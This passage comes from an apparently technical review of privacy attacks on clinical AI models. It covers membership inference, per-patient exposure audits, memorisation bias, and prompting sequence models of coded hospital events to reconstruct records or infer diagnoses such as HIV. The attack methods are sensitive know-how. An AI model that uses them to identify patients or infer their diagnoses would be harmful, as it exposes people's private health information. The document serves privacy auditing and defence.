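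Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, kept every token's loss and modelled how the losses vary together. Their version of LiRA replaces each bell curve with a multivariate one, which has a mean for every token and a covariance for every pair. They tested it on two language models with passages of 128 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it found up to 87.5 times as many training passages as LiRA on the average loss, so an audit that used only the average may have missed many training records. With fewer than 16 reference models, however, the average did slightly better. A clinical window of 2,048 tokens would need about 2.1 million variances and covariances, so an attacker would have to simplify heavily, for instance by averaging the losses within short blocks.

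*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) found that training texts differed more clearly from other texts in the first 100 tokens than in the last 100. Later codes in a clinical record, such as the next dialysis session, are often predictable from earlier ones, so a patient's first admissions may likewise be better evidence of membership.

Many trajectories are also too long for one window. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, handled this problem in heart recordings by cutting them into ten-second windows, sampling up to 2,000 per patient and averaging the 50 highest scores. This preserves evidence found in only a few windows, but patients with more windows are more likely to get high scores by chance. For hospital records, the comparison patients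 should therefore have histories of similar length.

### Tests on clinical sequences

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a membership test on EHRMamba2, the model of coded events they trained on MIMIC-IV. They took 10,000 samples from the training and test cohorts, gave the model 1,024 tokens of each trajectory, and averaged the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens, as in Min-K%. Training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With samples of this size, an ordinary rank test would usually detect even an AUROC of 0.52, so this attack was probably very close to guessing.

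The result is reassuring about one attack that needs little computation. The attack used no reference models to show which records were easy to predict, and comparing two whole distributions can miss a few exposed patients. The attacker also needed 1,024 tokens of a patient's history, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that success with much less information would be far more worrying.

Llemr is a language model that answers questions about a patient's events. A separate network turns each event, such as a prescription or a laboratory test, into numbers that the language model receives with the question. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data, all based on MIMIC-IV, and scored the answers. In one attack they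 replaced the original pairs with paraphrases, since a real attacker is unlikely to know the exact wording.

| Attack on Llemr | AUROC | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.539 | 1.46% |
| Loss on paraphrases | 0.540 | 1.59% |
| Min-K%, three settings | 0.513–0.515 | 0.96–1.07% |
| Min-K%++, three settings | 0.514–0.549 | 0.96–1.40% |

Paraphrasing did not reduce the attacker's success, which suggests that the model retained something about the content as well as the wording. Min-K% was the weakest attack here, so its failure on EHRMamba2 is little evidence of whether a better attack would succeed.

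The average loss was 1.962 on training pairs and 2.216 on the others, which looks like a large gap for an AUROC of 0.539. If both sets of losses follow bell curves of equal width, their standard deviation is about seven times the gap. Most of this spread presumably reflects how hard each question is, and using reference models would remove much of it. Nemecek and colleagues did not use any, and they describe the study as work in progress. They also tested individual question-and-answer pairs, whereas an attacker could pool everything known about one patient.

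Calibration seems to help on clinical text. The attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) focuses on low-confidence tokens and uses a comparison between two models. On a medical dataset, it reached an AUROC of about 0.73 against two fine-tuned language models, 5 to 6 percentage points above the best rival attack, and 0.57 against the older GPT-2.

### Strong attacks on large language models

For years, attacks on large language models did little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the models were safe or the attacks were poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) answered much of this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them using LiRA with 128 reference models.

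After one pass over a dataset of the usual size for each model, membership inference achieved AUROCs from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, because their datasets were also larger. When dataset size was fixed, vulnerability rose with model size. Longer texts and texts that appeared late in training also tended to be easier to identify as training data.

Repeated passes over the training data made a large difference to attack success. The attack's AUROC was 0.620 on a model trained for one pass over its full dataset, but 0.744 when the model was trained for two passes over half of it. On another model, AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes, although at very low false-positive rates the model was sometimes less exposed after later passes than after earlier ones. The Boston model was trained for about 500 passes. Pass counts for text are a poor guide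 to those for coded events, but the high count is still a good reason to try a stronger attack than Min-K% on clinical models. Training 128 reference models at four days each would take 512 machine-days, while RMIA with one or two reference models would take four to eight.

A successful membership attack doesn't mean that an attacker can recover the text. Of the 1,000 examples that the LiRA attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were in the training set. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of these with meaningful probability, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

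### When a different year or hospital gives the answer away

Many published tests break the rule that both groups must come from the same population. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that attackers can then often tell the groups apart without querying the model. If the training texts predate 2023 and the others do not, dates and topics are enough to separate them. Small differences in how researchers collected the two groups can have the same effect, and even groups that match on average may differ in their outliers.

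The same problem arises with patient records. MIMIC-IV ends in 2019, so a comparison group from 2021 would contain codes for COVID-19 that no training patient has. A comparison group from another hospital may have different blood tests, or different codes for the same illness. The model will have a higher loss on these unfamiliar patterns, so the attack will appear to succeed even if the model retains nothing about any individual.

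A simple safeguard is to train a small classifier to predict, from the records alone, which ones were in the training data. It should do no better than guessing. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied this check to recent text and image benchmarks, and most failed badly.

In Wang and colleagues' heart-recording study, attacks on the embeddings reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for two types of encoder on each of two small cohorts. But the comparison patients came from other datasets, with different equipment and original sampling rates from 128 to 1,000 measurements per second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could explain part of the result, and rightly argue that recognising a contributing hospital is itself a privacy risk. However, their attacker already had examples from known training patients and might have recognised the hospital's equipment from the raw signal. A perfect score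 is therefore poor evidence that the encoder memorised any patient's data. On the largest dataset, the same attack scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, had the same problem with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Using RMIA with a single ready-made reference model, they reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training patients came from one hospital and the comparison patients from another, so Knolle and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with those from a random split. They add that a real attacker would face such differences too. Still, we cannot tell from these figures how much of the attack's success came from memorisation.

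An outsider may be unable to fix this. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can know an attack's false-positive rate without records that could have been in the training data but, by chance, were not. A hospital can create such a group by holding back a random tenth of its patients before training, but a patient who suspects that a company used their record usually has no such group. The tests on EHRMamba2 and Llemr took the training records and the comparison records from divisions of the same Boston data, which makes this kind of false success much less likely.

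### How reliable an accusation is

Even with a known false-positive rate, most accusations can be wrong if few people are training patients, as in the earlier example of the town. If the prior probability that a person is in the training data is $\pi$, the chance that a flagged person really is a training patient is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose that 5% of a city's 100,000 residents are in the training data.

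| | Cautious attack | Loose attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 8% |
| Training patients flagged, out of 5,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Other residents flagged, out of 95,000 | 9.5 | 7,600 |
| Reliability of an accusation | 84% | 6% |

The loose attack finds ten times as many training patients as the cautious one, and its membership advantage, as Yeom and colleagues define it, is also larger (2 percentage points against 0.99). Yet its flags are almost worthless as evidence. Being flagged multiplies the odds that someone is a training patient by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which is only 1.25 for the loose attack but 100 for the cautious one. Differential privacy protects patients essentially by limiting this ratio.

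The same arithmetic applies to Hayes and colleagues' result. Half the examples in their test were training data, and 71% of LiRA's top 1,000 guesses were right. With a prior of 5%, guesses based on equally strong evidence would be right about 12% of the time. An attacker can raise the prior with outside knowledge, for example by finding out that somebody attended the hospital in the right years. But if most of the hospital's patients are in the training data, the attacker learns nearly everything from that outside knowledge, before querying the model.

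Attackers also have to choose a cut-off without knowing which records were in the training data. Jebreel and colleagues set LiRA's cut-off on reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Against image classifiers they had trained to avoid overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. A positive result was 91% reliable when the prior probability of membership was 10% and 67% reliable when it was 1%, and the second figure varied greatly between target models. Repeating the attack with new random seeds flagged a substantially different set of images, though the overall ranking was more stable. A hospital therefore shouldn't use a single run to decide which patients need protection.

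None of this makes every patient safe, since patient-level audits of diagnostic classifiers have found a few people whom attacks identify almost perfectly.

### When membership itself is harmful

The harm depends mainly on how the developers chose their patients, as with the London psychiatric collection used for Foresight. Knolle and colleagues give another example, a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who identifies a person as a training patient also learns that the person had cancer.

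Zarifzadeh and colleagues trace membership inference to Homer and colleagues (2008), who compared one person's DNA variants at thousands of positions with their average frequencies in a group's pooled genetic data. Each position revealed almost nothing, but together they could show whether the person belonged to the group. If the group consisted of the patients in a disease study, its published averages could reveal who had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such statistics from open access.

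What an attacker already knows limits the harm from membership inference on patient trajectories. Someone who has a complete psychiatric record learns little from discovering that it was used to train a psychiatric model. The danger is greater when the attacker has only an innocuous part of the record and membership in the training cohort reveals a sensitive fact. For example, an employer could test an applicant's blood results and vaccination history against a model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic to infer whether the applicant was a patient there.

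At the other extreme, membership in a model trained on a whole country's records would reveal almost nothing, because nearly everyone is in the data. Membership in the MIMIC-IV data falls in between, revealing that a person went to a particular Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. That could matter to somebody hiding from an abusive partner, but it does not reveal a diagnosis. Fine-tuning can change how much membership reveals. If a specialist clinic fine-tunes a general model on its own patients' records, membership in the clinic's dataset reveals what kind of specialist the person saw.

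## Why some patients are far more exposed than the average

An attack that barely beats guessing across a whole dataset may still be right about a few of the patients in it almost every time. The usual test attacks one model and pools the results for thousands of patients, so a correct guess about any one of them could be luck. To measure one person's risk, an auditor needs many models, some trained on that person's records and some not.

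Knolle and colleagues published such an audit of seven medical datasets in *Nature* in June 2026. All their models were diagnostic classifiers, which take one record and return probabilities for a few labels, rather than sequence models trained on patient trajectories. The results therefore show how unevenly risk can fall on patients, but not how large it is for a clinical foundation model of coded events.

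### Scoring one patient

Five of the datasets contain images (two sets of chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs and retinal scans) and one contains electrocardiograms (ECGs). The seventh, MIMIC-IV-ED, covers 418,007 emergency visits by 201,213 patients at the Boston hospital, with 64 features per visit. For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 networks of about 1.5 million parameters on random halves of the patients. Each patient's records were therefore in the training data of 100 of the networks.

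The auditors took each model's confidence $p$ in the correct label and converted it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives scores that roughly follow a bell curve. The AUROC for a single record is then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group of models, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not.

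Suppose the models trained without a record have a mean score of 1.0 (73% confidence), the models trained with it have a mean of 2.5 (92%), and both standard deviations are 0.5. The means are 1.5 apart and the denominator is 0.71, so the result is $\Phi(2.12)$, or about 0.98. The table gives the result for other gaps, along with the share of training runs in which an attacker would detect that the patient was in the training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

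| Gap between the means | AUROC for the record | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.8% |
| 1.16 | 0.95 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 46% |

Knolle and colleagues call an attack near-perfect once its AUROC reaches 0.95. But an attacker who can tolerate very few false positives would still miss a patient with that AUROC in most training runs. This estimate assumes that the attacker knows both bell curves of attack scores, one for models trained on the patient's record and one for models trained without it.

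A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying any one record as training data reveals that the patient's data was used. However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high by chance. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied the same method to small classifiers trained on embeddings of chest X-rays. When they assigned patients to models at random, so that there was nothing to detect, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.606. When they used each patient's highest score, the number of records accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation between patients. When they used the average or the score of one randomly chosen record, it accounted for 4% or less in all but one type of classifier. Patients with many records may therefore be less exceptional than their highest scores suggest, but chance on this scale cannot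 produce scores of 0.95.

### High scores behind a near-chance average

Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly vulnerable patients in every dataset, although the attack performed close to random guessing when measured over all patients together. These patients were vulnerable even though the researchers had taken the usual precautions against overfitting, including keeping the checkpoint that did best on unseen data, and their models came within a few percentage points of published accuracy.

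Even the pooled true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate can miss the most exposed patients. If an attack fully exposes one patient in 10,000 and guesses at random about the rest, its true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01% is only 0.02%, compared with 0.01% for guessing alone. Knolle and colleagues therefore want audits to report results for each patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues make a similar case for models of coded events, and want auditors to establish which pieces of information expose a patient.

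An individual's results can also vary from one training run to the next. When Hayes and colleagues attacked text models, the probability of correctly identifying a given training text had an average standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For many texts, this probability was so close to 50% that a new random seed could change the attack's answer. Averaging over 200 models removes much of this noise, but the result describes a patient's average exposure under a training method. The single model that a hospital deploys may expose a patient with a middling score more or less than that.

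An attacker will rarely hold a complete record, so Knolle and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with parts of the records missing. For the emergency visits, they kept 20 features that an outsider might plausibly learn, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs on arrival, and set the other 44 to zero. For the ECGs, they kept one of the 12 leads. The attacks generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores. The attacker still had to know the correct label, which for the emergency visits was whether the hospital admitted the patient.

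### Model size and length of training

On Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin photographs, near-perfect attacks became far more common as the models grew.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share with an AUROC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger residual network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

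The dataset does not identify patients, so Knolle and colleagues treated each photograph as a different person. The largest jump, a hundredfold, came when the images were finer and the number of parameters barely changed. The team also used the training settings from their initial tuning for every model size, and these may have suited the larger models poorly. Model size evidently matters, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

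Diagnostic accuracy rose with exposure on the skin photographs, as the long-tail theory predicts. Exposure also rose on the much larger CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, though from a lower level. But there the transformers made worse diagnoses than the residual networks, so the higher risk to patients brought no diagnostic benefit.

Knolle and colleagues think that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Results from Askari and Golnari suggest that developers can still avoid much of the exposure. They trained a small neural network on CheXpert embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image encoder for radiology. After five passes over the data, 2.9% of patients had a score of at least 0.9. After 30 passes, 59.3% did, but the network's diagnostic AUROC was 0.770 both times. On a second X-ray collection, going from five to 30 passes raised the share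 from 2.8% to 16.9% and diagnostic AUROC only from 0.801 to 0.806. RAD-DINO's own training data included CheXpert, so the CheXpert figures may not be typical. Hospitals that build small classifiers on embeddings from a clinical foundation model could also stop training early.

### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared patients in the highest-scoring 1% of records with those in the whole dataset. In MIMIC-IV-ED, this top 1% contained 31% more records from Black patients than their share of the data would predict, and 18% more from patients with cancer. For patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, the excess was 126%, so about 2.3% of Medicaid records were in the top 1%. The great majority of these patients are no more exposed than anyone else, and being in the top 1% doesn't by itself mean that an attack would succeed.

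The result was more extreme for mammograms. Images with a finding suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset, even though the models had learned only to predict breast density and had never received information about tumours. Most of the large excesses were in groups that made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with excess.

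Askari and Golnari found that exposure was higher for patients with several findings, rare findings or images unlike anyone else's. This is compatible with the excess exposure among small groups, since a dataset with few patients of some kind has fewer records similar to theirs. They found no support for the idea that a model exposes minority patients because its embeddings encode their race, sex or age. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, how clearly the embeddings revealed a patient's demographics had practically no relationship with that patient's exposure. Removing the demographic information that a linear model could read left the attack just as successful.

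But even with all the factors they considered, Askari and Golnari could explain only 7% to 30% of the variation once they stopped using the maximum. A hospital could not reliably identify its most exposed patients from their charts.

### What this audit would cost for a sequence model

Knolle and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The 200 versions of the Boston model of coded events would need 800 machine-days, about 21 times as long if the hardware is comparable. The method can be applied to generative models with little change, and Knolle and colleagues call for approximations that need less computation. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle plans to study generative healthcare models next.

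An auditor who only wants to find the worst cases could probably use fewer models. If the scores follow bell curves and the models have retained nothing about any patient, about 85 of the 228,508 Boston patients would still reach an AUROC of 0.9 by chance with 20 models, 10 trained with each patient and 10 without. With 40 models, the expected number is below one. Using 40 models would cut the computing time to 160 machine-days, but would give poor estimates for patients with small effects.

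Random labels take even less compute, because they need only one extra model. In the test by Stibbe and colleagues, the full-scale model at its best checkpoint gave the correct label a probability above 75% for one training patient, and gave the wrong label a probability that high for one other. The model they overtrained on 1,000 patients gave the correct label a probability above 75% for 979 of them. This is the only patient-by-patient measurement on coded events at full scale, and it shows no badly exposed minority. But it is narrow, because every patient had the same kind of one-token secret, and the record of a patient with a rare disease and an unusual drug contains much more for a model to retain.

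### How old records change later predictions

In September 2026, Knolle and colleagues reported a related effect they call memorisation bias. If a model was trained on a patient's old records, its predictions about that patient's new records can shift towards the patient's earlier state of health. This could affect many people, because hospitals often use a model on the population that supplied its training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for instance, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the same programme.

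The researchers used emergency visits, chest X-rays and two ECG collections, the larger with 1.8 million patients. They split each returning patient's records at a point in time, chosen so that at least one condition first appeared in the later part. As in the June audit, they trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients, but used only the earlier records. For each patient, they compared the models trained on that patient's earlier records with the models that weren't, testing both groups on the later records. As a check, they also grouped the models at random and found no significant differences.

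On the emergency visits, the three types of model that had differed so widely on their training records also differed on later ones.

| | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later records with a significant change | 2.25% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Largest change on a later record, in percentage points | 16.7 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| AUROC on unseen patients | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.825 |

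The random forest and the neural network were equally accurate, but the forest's predictions changed for about 18 times as many later records. A hospital can therefore reduce the effect considerably by its choice of model. Most changes were small, but across the four datasets some exceeded 70 percentage points. The effect became rarer and weaker with time, though in the larger ECG collection it still appeared in some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

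The shift can make a model miss a new illness. If a model trained on several normal ECGs from a woman who later has a heart attack, it may give the heart attack a lower probability than an otherwise identical model that never trained on her data. Knolle and colleagues found that models detected significantly fewer new conditions in patients whose earlier records they had trained on. For patients whose health had not changed, these models were better at both detecting conditions and ruling them out. A hospital that tests a model on returning patients could therefore overestimate its accuracy, since the health of most returning patients has not changed.

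These findings show the direction of the effect, but not how often it would harm anyone. The researchers calculated the loss of detection only for later records where they had already found memorisation, and they chose the split to produce more new conditions than usual. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and no clinicians were involved who might have caught them. If the effect proves harmful, de-identification will make it harder to prevent, because the hospital can't easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

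### An attacker with a different record

The standard membership test gives the attacker the same record that the model may have trained on. Memorisation bias suggests that a later record of the same patient might sometimes be enough. Knolle and colleagues observe that the signal used in membership attacks extends to later records, but they did not attempt an attack with those records, so the claim that a later record might be enough is an inference from their results.

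The attacker would run an attack with reference models, as in LiRA, but on the new record. They would have to look for differences in both directions, because training on a patient's old records makes a model more confident about the new one if the patient's health is unchanged and less confident if there is a new illness. Looking in both directions would make the attack somewhat less accurate.

Such an attack would probably work on far fewer patients than the 2.25% in the table. The researchers had 100 models in each group, so they could detect very small differences. By a rough calculation that treats their test as a comparison of two means, a later record could count as significantly changed with an AUROC of only about 0.63. An attacker has only one target model and would need a much larger difference to be confident.

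For the patients it did work on, however, the attack could do more harm than the standard one, because the attacker could start from a record that reveals nothing sensitive. In the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle describes a hypothetical person who applies for private insurance years after successful cancer treatment and pays more because the insurer learns that a tumour model was trained on their data. An insurer is more likely to have records from a recent check-up than the old hospital record, and the attack might need only the check-up records.

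It is unknown whether any of this applies to patient trajectories. An auditor could find out by training sequence models only on patients' earlier admissions, then scoring the later admissions without giving the models the earlier ones as context.

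## Prompting a model for the rest of a patient's record

Membership inference reveals at most that a patient was in the training data. An attacker who wants the contents of the record can enter the part they know and see what the model adds. The usual test, which Tonekaboni and colleagues use to define generative memorisation, gives the model a prefix from its training data and checks whether it reproduces exactly what follows. The model uses greedy decoding, which means it always chooses the most likely next token. Carlini and colleagues call text that passes this test extractable.

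Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented duplicated text in their test sample. A model with 6 billion parameters reproduced the next 50 tokens for 33% of passages when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens, and for 65% when prompted with the preceding 450. Some of these passages would be easy for any language model to complete, so they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

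### Counting attempts

Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but a real user can sample many continuations from one prompt. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count how many attempts an attacker needs. If one attempt produces the target with probability $p_z$, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. To have a probability $p$ of succeeding at least once, the attacker needs

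$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

In one example, greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token target but missed the next, which the model ranked second most likely. The text is therefore not extractable under the standard definition, but random sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly. An attacker would need about six attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of success. An auditor can calculate this probability, $p_z$, without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens.

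The attacker still has to recognise the right answer. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check a phone or credit card number by other means. A diagnosis is much harder to check, so an attacker who sees HIV in one continuation out of 20 has learned very little.

### Why exact matching suits text better

Suppose an attacker prompts a model with the invented record from the start of this report, up to the metformin. The rest of that hospital stay is five tokens: a time gap, the end of the stay, its length, discharge home and a billing group. A model that had never trained on the patient's record might give these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product, $p_z$, is about 17%, slightly higher than for the memorised text. A probability that high would be strong evidence of memorisation for 50 tokens of prose, but here it reflects only how short hospital stays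 usually end.

Long continuations have the opposite problem, because exact matching can miss real leaks. At the loss of about 0.86 per token that Placidi and colleagues reached on the Boston data, the chance of sampling a typical 100-token continuation exactly is below one in $10^{37}$. An exact match of this length would therefore be overwhelming evidence of memorisation. But the absence of one does little to show that the record is safe, because a continuation could get 99 tokens wrong and still reveal HIV in the remaining token. Exact matching also counts minor variations as errors, such as a different antibiotic for the same infection or two blood tests in reverse order.

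Hayes and colleagues also have a definition for near matches. As *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates it, at least one of $n$ attempts must come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, with probability at least $p$. For patient records, the hard part is choosing the distance. Tonekaboni and colleagues based theirs on the earth mover's distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one collection into another:

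$$d_{\text{EMD}}=\inf_{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}T_{ij}\,d\big(h(a_i),h(b_j)\big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are events in the generated and the real trajectory. The function $h$ turns each code into an embedding using MedBERT, a model of medical codes, and $d$ is small when two codes have related meanings. In the usual earth mover's distance, $T_{ij}$ is how much of $a_i$ is matched to $b_j$, and the calculation chooses these amounts to minimise the total weighted distance.

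Tonekaboni and colleagues also want to penalise events that occur at the wrong time, with a weight of 1 for every hour of misalignment. They use $T_{ij}$ for this weight too, so it is unclear from the formula how they combine the matching with the penalty. If they only multiply the difference in meaning by the time weight, two identical codes a week apart have a difference of zero and count as a perfect match, which is the opposite of what they intend.

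The measure was checked on an invented 76-year-old patient whose urinary infection led to sepsis. Replacing an antibiotic with a similar one changed the distance less than replacing it with an irrelevant drug. Altering laboratory results changed it more, and the records of unrelated patients were further away still.

### Reconstructing trajectories

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, the model of coded events on which their membership test had found almost nothing. They assumed that an attacker could only send prompts. For 3,000 training patients, they used five kinds of prompt: no information, the patient's age (the only demographic fact this model uses), or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. They sampled hundreds of 100-code continuations for each prompt.

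Longer prompts produced continuations that were closer, on average, to the real trajectory. Results varied widely between patients, and some continuations were no closer than ones generated from no information. The closest matches came from short records of mostly routine laboratory tests with normal values, so they exposed little. The model also generated rare codes less often than they appear in the training data.

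An attacker who supplies more information is more likely to get the model to recreate a patient's trajectory, as Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude, but this isn't evidence of memorisation. A doctor who has read 50 entries in a stranger's chart will also predict the next ones better than a doctor who has read ten. Stibbe and colleagues found that longer prompts improved reconstruction for held-out patients as well as training patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues used a test cohort for membership inference, but they report no comparison with held-out patients for this prompting test in the main text or the appendices.

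A forecasting test on the original version of the model does include such a comparison. In *EHRMamba*, Fallahpour, Alinoori and colleagues (2024) hid the last ten tokens of each record and had the model predict them.

| Tokens predicted | Accuracy on training patients | Accuracy on test patients |
|---|---|---|
| First | 38.8% | 36.2% |
| First two | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| First five | 27.5% | 27.0% |
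| All ten | 20.6% | 19.9% |

Mild memorisation could produce these gaps, but so could differences between the two groups. Patients in the pre-training data averaged 241 tokens each, compared with 345 for test patients, so the test patients may have been sicker and harder to predict. The original version included only procedures, drugs and laboratory tests, not diagnosis codes, so this result cannot show whether a model would reveal a diagnosis.

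### Sensitive diagnoses

In a second test, Tonekaboni and colleagues checked whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses from three groups: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis C, abuse of alcohol or other drugs, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They removed codes directly related to the condition from each prompt, and flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis.

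When the prompt contained only the patient's age, the model's predictions led to no flags, and the AUROCs for the three groups were 0.548, 0.622 and 0.604. Longer prompts gave better predictions.

| Diagnosis group | Codes in prompt | AUROC | Patients flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 10 | 0.672 | 17 | 6 | 35% | 0.4% |
| | 20 | 0.697 | 18 | 8 | 44% | 0.6% |
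| | 50 | 0.742 | 56 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0.706 | 105 | 49 | 47% | 2.3% |
| | 20 | 0.719 | 69 | 41 | 59% | 2.4% |
| | 50 | 0.751 | 281 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 10 | 0.669 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 0.4% |
| | 20 | 0.681 | 15 | 11 | 73% | 0.7% |
| | 50 | 0.724 | 280 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the diagnosis, and recall is the share of patients with the diagnosis whom the test flags. Tonekaboni and colleagues label their count column as positive predictions, but the counts fit the precision figures only if the column contains just the correct flags. The totals flagged in the table above are based on that reading.

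With 50 codes in the prompt, 72% of the patients flagged for mental illness had such a diagnosis, compared with 6% of all patients tested. This would be a serious leak if a stranger could infer it about a named person. But the figures could be the same even if the patients weren't in the training data, and again there is no held-out group for comparison. If doctors already knew about the illness, the codes left after removing the diagnosis from the prompt may include a test or drug that points to it, and a longer prompt will usually contain more of these clues.

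Tonekaboni and colleagues discuss two flagged patients in detail. One patient's prompt contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and more than 30% of the continuations included HIV. They regard this inference as sound medical reasoning. HIV is better known for depleting CD4 cells, but laboratories often count both cell types together and doctors often order the counts to monitor HIV, so the presence of the test was a strong clue.

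The other patient was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure because they see no relevant clue in the prompt. However, alcohol is a common cause of falls in middle age, and the model could have learned the connection from a whole hospital's emergency visits. The result is also very close to the cut-off. With 300 continuations, the standard error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so a repeat of the test could easily have produced a pass.

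The clue is more obvious in the HIV case, but only a comparison with models trained without the 48-year-old's record could show whether memorisation contributed to the 31%.

### Changing the patient's age

Tonekaboni and colleagues investigate flagged prompts by changing personal details and leaving everything else the same. With EHRMamba2, they changed the age. They infer that the model memorised an individual if a small change makes the sensitive diagnosis disappear, and that it learned a general pattern if the diagnosis persists at similar ages.

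They show results for two patients whose diagnoses the model had predicted correctly, one with hepatitis C and one with alcohol abuse. In both cases, predictions were consistent across similar ages. The predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell for older ages, which they interpret as a pattern the model learned from many people.

They also checked the method on a toy model of digit sequences, with a built-in rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 must produce the rare digit 9. The 9 appeared in every continuation of the original sequence, but in only 2.3% to 2.6% of continuations after they changed the first digit. The method therefore detects memorisation when the altered detail triggers the memorised output.

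In real records, a prediction can change sharply with age for ordinary medical reasons, such as the start of routine screening. Tonekaboni and colleagues give no figure for how small the change in age must be, or how large a shift in the prediction counts as memorisation. The test can also miss memorisation. Fifty codes may identify a patient even with the wrong age attached, so the model could still predict a memorised diagnosis after the age is changed, and the diagnosis would be mistaken for a general pattern. Running the same test on held-out patients would show how much predictions normally change with age, but it would not fix this second problem.

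### Prompting with a rare code

Patients with rare conditions are easier to identify, so Tonekaboni and colleagues also prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis or procedure code that appears only once in the training data. This test could be very informative because, if the model treats each code as a single token, anything it has learned about such a code came from one person.

Two codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, raised concern. But sedative dependence is a form of substance abuse, and manic episodes are on the researchers' list of sensitive mental illnesses. An attacker who could write either prompt would already know the sensitive information, or something very close to it. It would be more worrying if a rare but innocuous code, such as one for an unusual hand operation, led the model to predict the patient's HIV diagnosis.

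A separate analysis covered patients aged 85 and over, who make up about 5% of the dataset. The test for sensitive diagnoses flagged none of them at any prompt length, and AUROCs ranged from 0.465 to 0.566. However, there were few such diagnoses to find, since only about 0.6% of those with 50-code prompts had a substance-abuse diagnosis.

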